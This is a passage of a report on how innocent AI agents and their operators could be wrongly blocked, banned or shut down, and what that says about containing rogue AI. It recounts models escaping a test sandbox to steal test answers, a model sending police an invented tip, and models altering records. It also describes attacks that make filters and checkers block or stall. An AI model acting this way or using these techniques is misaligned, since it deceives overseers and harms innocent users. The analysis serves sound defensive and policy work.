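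Ida's host also acted on weak suspicion, but it took down her whole shop. When a filter wrongly blocks a request, Ida usually just gets a weaker answer, so a filter can reasonably act on much less evidence than a host.

A blocked request can do more harm in an emergency. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it asked commercial models to analyse the attacker's commands. The providers' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

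Account bans are harsher. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Spending five minutes on each would take about 650 reviewers working eight hours every day. Software therefore probably makes most of the decisions, although the total doesn't separate automatic bans from those a person approved. A ban also doesn't necessarily mean the user was dangerous, since Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban.

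Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and overturned 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of the appeals and one in every 271 bans. The success rate is well below the 30% that the European Commission reported for platforms, but the people who appeal may be very different. Customers have to log in to the banned account to use Anthropic's appeal form.

The signals behind these bans come from inside and outside the company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that scan conversations in real time, a system for user reports, and a check of uploaded images against hashes of known child sexual abuse material. Hash matches led to 84% of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent in the first half of 2026 to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such material. The matching runs on Anthropic's systems but depends on databases of images that somebody has already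 classified as illegal.

More complicated cases go to investigators. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* says investigators review activity found by detection tools, enforcement staff or outside intelligence partners, or found in public sources, and the company then bans the accounts involved. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and investigators identified them.

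OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began one investigation after a lead from WhatsApp. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the accounts belonged to a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create fake dating profiles and forged passports. OpenAI could check the lead against what the users had asked ChatGPT to do. A false lead about Ida would probably fail that check because her conversations are about wool.

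Conversations are weaker evidence of who was typing than of what was typed. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist who used stolen API keys, the secret codes that let a program use a service through a particular account. A developer that cuts off a stolen key also cuts off its rightful owner, at least until the owner gets a new one.

### Withdrawing a whole model

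Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of their report and responded on 12 June 2026, three days after the release, by ordering Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

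Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, which could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, and every model tested could do that too. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

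The researchers had found a real technique, and nobody was framing Anthropic. The dispute was about how dangerous the technique was, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the finding look minor. But the case shows that even when people make the decision, an order can take effect much faster than it is reversed, since this one took effect immediately and reversing it took 18 days.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such findings. The scale would rate a technique by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe findings, Anthropic plans to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms their severity. Confirming severity first would make it harder for an alarming but minor report to cause another withdrawal,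 if governments use the same scale.

### Isolating machines and revoking agents

Security software on a company network can disconnect a machine or disable an account when its activity resembles an attack. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a research system that may act without human approval only when the step can be undone. It may isolate an email or end a live session, but a person must approve wiping data or destroying a credential. Each proposed action comes with a script for reversing it, which staff can run with one click.

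The system first tries each action on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server. This could prevent a small alarm from shutting down a whole company, but it wouldn't show whether the alarm was false.

An agent also has credentials, digital passes that show other systems what it may do and for whom. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal and technical system for withdrawing them. If Ida revoked her agent's credential, every credential derived from it would also stop working, including those of any sub-agents it had started. She wouldn't have to find each sub-agent or rely on any of them to cooperate. A mistaken revocation would spread just as far, so if the agent had given stock, shipping and customer service to three sub-agents, all four would stop. Where that would cause serious losses, the paper proposes narrowing the agent's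 powers instead, with notice periods that the parties have agreed in advance.

Hardware could enforce such decisions almost instantly. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a reference design that monitors agents from a part of the system separate from the computer they run on. NVIDIA states that it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its permitted boundary, which is too fast for a person to approve. The agent's own behaviour triggers the quarantine, so Rolf couldn't cause one with a complaint, but he might by getting the agent to misbehave.

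Websites can also block agents, which they may recognise by declared name, network address, digital signature or behaviour, such as opening pages faster than a person could. Anyone can copy a declared name, but a signature is hard to forge without the operator's key. A site can infer little about an agent's intent from its behaviour. For example, the AI tool that Meta's engineers blamed for the suspension of the No Kings protest movement's account had apparently only been reading.

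### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face was a rare real test of containment because the intruder was a group of AI models acting outside their operator's control. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had been measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual filters switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in software that supplied it with program packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and broke in to take them.

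They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Software that uses AI to sort security alerts detected the intrusion, and the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to its technical report. The next day it connected the activity to the break-in and began containment. It later deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part.

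Hugging Face could remove the models from its network without knowing whose they were, because all the evidence it needed was on its own machines. Switching them off was up to OpenAI, which began containment a week after the compromise. Anyone else who wanted to stop the models at their source would first have had to identify that source. The models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services and had relayed traffic through one of those accounts, so an investigator who traced them only that far might have blamed the account's owner.

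Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

### Plans for a rogue AI

In 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described how rogue AI agents might acquire resources and multiply. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises METR's conclusion that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down stealthy groups of such agents. METR still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for this danger and focused on more general abilities, such as adapting and working autonomously. If the main difficulty is finding the agents, being able to shut them down faster won't help much, and pressure to find them could lead investigators to act on weaker evidence.

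The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has studied more drastic responses. Its paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that a country might be able to carry out alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world. They are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. The pulse is produced by a nuclear explosion far above the ground and can damage electronics over a huge area. Neither a pulse nor a shutdown can target only the machines running the rogue AI, so a government that used one because of a false alarm would hit millions of innocent systems, even though nobody had framed them individually.

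In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that identifying who was responsible was a key need. The Hugging Face case gives some idea of how hard that can be, though it was simpler in one way because OpenAI came forward.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes preparing responses in advance and matching them to the severity of the incident. It separates a sophisticated, deeply entrenched rogue AI from a "nuisance rogue", which may resist being shut down but lacks the abilities or access to be hard to contain. The strongest measures include cutting off parts of networks and denying the AI computing power. National regulators would have authority to order emergency shutdowns across industries, and the means to divide networks would be set up beforehand. These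 preparations would save time in an emergency, but officials would still need enough evidence to tell a nuisance rogue from a catastrophic threat.

### Powers in US bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order this after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a loss of control would be one of the grounds. A company that ignored a shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to obey an order before contesting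 it, even if it were sure the order rested on a false report.

Three broader proposals would let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. They differ in where the evidence would come from:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halting order |
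| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months, so the government could halt a model well before the new testing system could supply evidence. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and reserves the emergency power for "serious and immediate danger". None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress.

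California, New York and Illinois already require developers to report serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with an earlier federal draft. The draft made incidents reportable even if they caused no actual harm, but unlike the state laws, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. Such deception is probably one of the earliest signs of a rogue AI, and the developer's own records are the most likely place to find it.

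### Who supplies the signal

The source of a signal largely determines who could falsify it:

| Measure | Status | Where the signal comes from | Does a person approve first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on a response | In use | Developer's record of the conversation | No |
| Account ban | In use | Developer's records, users' reports and partners' leads | In investigated cases |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | Happened in June 2026 | Outside researchers' report | Yes |
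| SENTINEL-RL's response | Research system | Network owner's records | Only if the step is irreversible |
| NVIDIA Sentry's quarantine | Reference design | Operator's hardware | No |
| Revocation of credentials | Proposed | Agent's owner, or a trigger agreed in advance | Depends on the agreement |
| Website's block on behaviour | In use | Website's own records | Usually not |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Probably companies, agencies or outside reports | Yes |

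Anyone can write an outside report, while altering an operator's records normally takes a break-in. But those records can contain text written by strangers, as server logs do. If Ida's agent reads her customers' emails, the developer's filter may scan them too, so Rolf could get text to the filter by emailing her.

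## How an innocent AI system could be framed

Rolf could frame Ida's agent the same way he might frame her shop, by reporting it falsely, forging evidence in its name, or planting something that sets off a detector. Researchers and attackers have demonstrated parts of each method. But there seems to be no published, confirmed case in which somebody framed an innocent AI system and got it banned or shut down. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because an operator whose agent stops working may never learn why.

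| Route | What the attacker needs | What might respond | What would clear the target | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report | A believable story | Account ban, suspension by a host, government order | The developer's and host's records | Inferred from ordinary abuse reports |
| Forged identity | The agent's declared name, or its stolen key | A website's block, suspension by a host, revoked credentials | The sender's address or signature, unless the attacker stole the key | Impersonation is common; wrongful containment is inferred |
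| Planted content | A way to get text or pictures to the agent | A filter or monitor, perhaps an account ban | The planted item, if somebody finds it | Blocked requests and halted agents; bans are inferred |

### False reports of rogue behaviour

A host can check a phishing report by opening the page. If Rolf reports that Ida's agent has been copying itself onto other people's machines, the host has a harder time checking. The behaviour may have stopped, and a rogue agent might hide it, so an inspection that finds nothing wrong is weaker evidence of innocence than finding that a supposed phishing page is a harmless checkout page.

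Real incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, make a false report of rogue AI more believable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four others, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests because a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. As such incidents accumulate, recipients will reasonably expect more reports of rogue AI to be true.

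The developer can check what Ida's agent asked its model to do, and the host can check whether her machine contacted the supposed victims. Nobody has measured how often they would make these checks before acting.

AI models can also write false reports. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), which quotes the company's report. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out sending forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

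The tip did no known damage. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

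The incident shows that a model can send an authority a plausible false report when nobody has asked it to deceive anyone. It wasn't framing, because the message accused no particular person and nothing suggests an intent to harm anyone. No detective read the tip, so the incident doesn't show that such a tip would fool one. The delay is more worrying for someone in Ida's position, because Anthropic's complete record of who had written the tip couldn't have helped a wrongly accused person until somebody looked at it.

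It is harder to test whether a model would frame someone deliberately. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, a document about the model's behaviour quoted on Simon Willison's blog, mentions a test scenario about framing a person for financial crimes. Anthropic didn't publish the full results because the model often said it recognised the scenarios as tests, so its behaviour was a poor guide to what it would do in a real situation.

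### Traffic in another agent's name

Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, scanners at 824 internet addresses requested passwords and access keys from web servers under the names of well-known AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* summarises these findings by the monitoring company GreyNoise. The false "ClaudeBot" label was identical to the one Anthropic's crawler uses. A site owner who checked only the name could have concluded that Anthropic was trying to steal passwords.

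The genuine crawlers were easy to clear because their operators publish the addresses they use, and none of the requests with forged names came from those addresses. Anthropic's real crawler also behaved differently from the six false crawlers that GreyNoise compared with it. Robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may read, accounted for 12% of the real crawler's requests, while the false crawlers never requested it. The real crawler never requested a password file.

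GreyNoise didn't identify the people behind the scanners. They presumably wanted the passwords and used the names as cover, with no apparent wish to get Anthropic blocked. PPC Land doesn't report any site wrongly blocking a genuine crawler as a result.

Impersonation is common elsewhere too. DataDome's *AI traffic report* counted 16.4 million requests in February 2026 that falsely used the name of a Meta agent, and 7.9 million that falsely used the name of ChatGPT's agent. HUMAN Security found in 2025 that about one in 18 requests labelled as coming from AI crawlers was forged. Both companies sell protection against bots, so they benefit if the problem looks large, but their counts agree with GreyNoise's that a name proves very little.

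Many websites wouldn't react to a forged name. When DataDome visited 698,214 sites while posing as an AI assistant, 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged it. This is bad for security, but it also means an attacker who misbehaves in an agent's name may fail to get the agent blocked.

An outdated address list can make a genuine crawler look like an impostor. In August 2026, Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in a single unannounced update. Sites that still had the old list were missing two-thirds of the genuine addresses. A writer for Search Engine Journal describes a check with three possible results: verified, spoofed and unverifiable. The third result prevents a failed download or a missing record from counting as evidence of guilt.

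Ida's agent is harder to clear than a large company's crawler because few websites will have a list of her IP addresses. A digital signature would help. In May 2025, Cloudflare, which provides security services to websites, proposed a scheme for signing requests, but few AI companies have adopted it. If Ida's agent signed its requests, she would have something close to what cryptographers call non-frameability, as long as nobody stole her key.

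The address check is also less useful when the host suspects a rogue AI. A request from the wrong address is good evidence that an ordinary crawler didn't send it. But a rogue agent can relay its traffic through someone else's account, as the Hugging Face intruders did, so the host still has to find out whether Ida's agent was behind the traffic.

### Making filters block innocent requests

Attacks on safety filters are the best-tested part of this subject. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) made filters reject legitimate users' requests by adding a short piece of text to each request. In their main scenario, the attacker alters the template that the user's software wraps around each request, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the software or tricking the user into installing a bad template. A search program looks for short text that doesn't look dangerous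 and makes the filter reject as many harmless requests as possible.

The researchers could see the internal workings of Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta that anyone can download, and needed only about 30 characters of text to make it block more than 97% of requests. They couldn't see the workings of GPT-4o, and no text they tried made it block more than 15.5% of requests on average. Text designed for Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o block only 0.7%.

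The models are old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The threat model also assumes an attacker who can change Ida's software, and such an attacker could simply break it. The researchers answer that an unexplained refusal is less conspicuous than a crash. Their tests of two defences are more troubling, because both reduced the attack's success but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

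Later researchers found ways to do this without touching the user's software. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack on AI systems that search a collection of documents before answering. The attacker plants a document that comes up for a chosen question and contains an obviously forbidden request. The system reacts to that request and refuses to answer the harmless question. If Ida's agent searched customers' reviews for answers about wool, Rolf might need only to post a review.

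*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that pictures can also trigger false flags. The researchers altered harmless photographs so slightly that they still looked normal, and four publicly available filters wrongly flagged about 76% to 86% of them on one set of photographs. When the researchers aimed for a particular label, such as violent crime or sexual content, the filter gave it in 77% to 81% of attempts. This is closer to framing than a simple block is, because a developer might count a false label of violent crime against the customer's account. A person who opened the picture would see at once that the label was wrong.

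Shi and colleagues needed the filter's internal details to design each picture, and a picture designed for one filter fooled another less than 4% of the time. Rolf would therefore struggle against a developer that keeps its filter private. The filters flagged at most 0.4% of the unaltered pictures, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that the researchers had chosen pictures that a filter had already classified as safe. The 0.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often filters block innocent material in ordinary use.

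Some defences make an agent easy to stop with everyday words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested agents trained to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. With one defence, agents refused 70% to 71% of harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override", even in software documentation. A customer who emailed Ida to say "please ignore my last message" might have triggered such a refusal. Another defence wrongly refused 3% to 7% of general texts but 45% to 65% of texts about security. The test used 61 texts, so these percentages are rough.

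Dedicated filters did much better in a similar test in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026). On harmless requests containing three suspicious words, the worst filter flagged 10.6% and two flagged none. Filters can evidently avoid false alarms from ordinary words, though these requests weren't tailored to fool a particular filter.

An attacker can also stop an agent without making it look guilty. Many agents now have a second AI model that checks each action before they take it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembled the checker's own safety analysis, which led the checker to keep analysing instead of reaching a verdict. It produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and in one multi-agent system the delay grew by a factor of up to 148, enough to make a two-second check take almost five minutes. If agents share a checker, one planted document can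 delay all of them.

The operator can set a time limit, but then has to decide whether the agent stops or continues when the checker doesn't finish. Stopping means Rolf has disabled the agent with a document, while continuing may let him get a harmful action past the checker. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable checkers could be more badly affected because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

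### A stop signal that anyone could plant

The closest thing to a real case involves text that Anthropic published so developers could test how their software handled a refusal. Claude stopped responding when it read the text. In *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), an AI agent built on Claude recounts that somebody put this text on its Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch". The agent's session then ended whenever a scheduled task fetched the page.

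The logs recorded usage policy violations instead of an error, which made it look as if the innocent agent had done something wrong for the 12 hours it took to find the cause. The first response was to take away its Wikipedia task, but that didn't help because the text was also in the agent's saved history. The attacker needed only the ability to edit a public page. The agent doesn't report an account ban, and its story hasn't been independently confirmed.

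Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* confirms the general mechanism and explains that the refusals would continue until somebody removed the text from the conversation's history. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026. Before then, a website owner writing as aphyr had described in *Blocking Claude* using the text to keep Claude away from web pages, not to make it look guilty.

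The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik noted that if a company used Claude to review documents, someone could put the text in a document and end the review before the checks ran. A participant in the online discussion *Where are the token level LLM kill switches* raised the same problem for any universal stop signal, since criminals could put the signal in malicious software to prevent AI systems from examining the software. A stop signal meant for rogue AI would need some way to prove who had issued it. Otherwise, Rolf could use it on Ida's agent.

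### Getting an innocent operator's agent to misbehave

Planted text might also persuade an agent to do something it shouldn't, and a detector would then correctly report what the agent did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors the company's models during tests. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A hidden instruction that led a model to probe its surroundings could presumably trigger the classifier. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would end only one test.

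Suppose Ida's host used a similar system and an email from Rolf got her agent to probe other shops. The host would be right to disconnect the agent, because an agent that attacks others at a stranger's request is dangerous. Ida would be innocent, but her agent would need fixing before it went back online. An intact transcript would help clear her, since it would contain both Rolf's email and what the agent did next.

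A developer that looked only at the number of violations might close Ida's account without reading the transcript. There don't appear to be any published reports of this happening after injected instructions, so the risk of an account ban is inferred from how filters and strikes work.

### From a forged signal to a shutdown

A hypothetical attack could combine a forged identity with a false report. Rolf sends suspicious requests to several shops in the name of Ida's AI agent, and the shops' security software reports them. He then tells Ida's hosting provider that the agent has escaped her control and is running on other people's machines, which would explain why the requests didn't come from hers.

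| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed | Cost to Rolf |
|---|---|---|
| The shops' software records the requests and complains | 80% | $40 |
| The host takes the complaints as a sign of a rogue agent | 50% | $20 |
| The host disconnects Ida's machine before checking its traffic | 25% | None |
| The machine stays offline for days instead of an hour | 50% | None |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%. If Ida then loses $2,000, as in the original case, her expected loss is $100, ignoring the cost of shorter interruptions. Rolf spends $60 whether or not the attack works, so the ratio of her expected loss to his cost is about 1.7, compared with 100 when he reported her checkout page. With a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, Rolf's expected cost would rise to $160 and the ratio would fall to 0.6.

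Halving any of the four chances halves the result, but some of them are much more uncertain than others. The next table changes one at a time, with no penalty:

| Chance that varies | Plausible range | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The shops' software complains | 60% to 95% | 1.3 to 2.0 |
| The host suspects a rogue agent | 20% to 80% | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| The host acts before checking | 1% to 90% | 0.07 to 6 |
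| The machine stays offline for days | 20% to 80% | 0.7 to 2.7 |

The most important assumption about the host is therefore how often it checks before acting. The range is wide because a host with good traffic records and someone on call could check almost every time, while one that automates disconnection would almost never do so. Even then, the host could limit Ida's loss by checking immediately after the disconnection.

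The size of the target can matter even more. If the same agent served 1,000 shops like Ida's and one decision disconnected it from all of them, the loss would be 1,000 times as large. Even if the host was very careful with such an important customer and acted before checking only 1% of the time, the ratio would still be about 67. An attacker who wanted to do the most damage would therefore choose a shared service, provided that the host would shut it down on similar evidence.

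### Whether AI systems are easier to frame

The argument that AI systems are easier to frame starts with what the recipient of a report could lose. If ignoring a real rogue agent would cost Ida's host $1 million and a wrongful disconnection only $100, the host would have reason to disconnect Ida even if the accusation had only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. A busy employee could confidently put very few accusations below that probability. Ordinary agents also run code, contact strangers and work through the night, all of which can look suspicious.

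Investigators may give less weight to a suspect AI system's own records. In case studies by Anthropic, models altered records and mislabelled a transcript. An investigator who suspects an agent of deception has good reason to distrust a log that the agent could have edited, even if the agent is innocent and the log is accurate.

A counterargument is that AI companies can examine their systems' past behaviour far more thoroughly than anyone could examine Ida's. After finding the incidents in its tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If someone falsely accused a model of a break-in during those tests, Anthropic could check the transcripts for the supposed attack.

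But an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four incidents, from January. Anthropic found it in August, after publicly describing the other three. A developer's first statement that it has found nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, and a thorough search may take longer than a government or a host will wait. Some outsiders will also hesitate to accept a review in which Claude examined the conduct of Claude models.

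The argument from logs is strong when the developer decides whether to close an account, because the developer can check its own records first. It is weaker when a host or an official decides, because they have to ask for the records and trust the answer. Logs that the developer or host keeps out of the agent's reach also deserve more trust than logs on the agent's own machine. If Ida ran a downloaded model on her home computer, the developer would have no transcript, and the most detailed record of her agent's actions might be one the agent could have changed.
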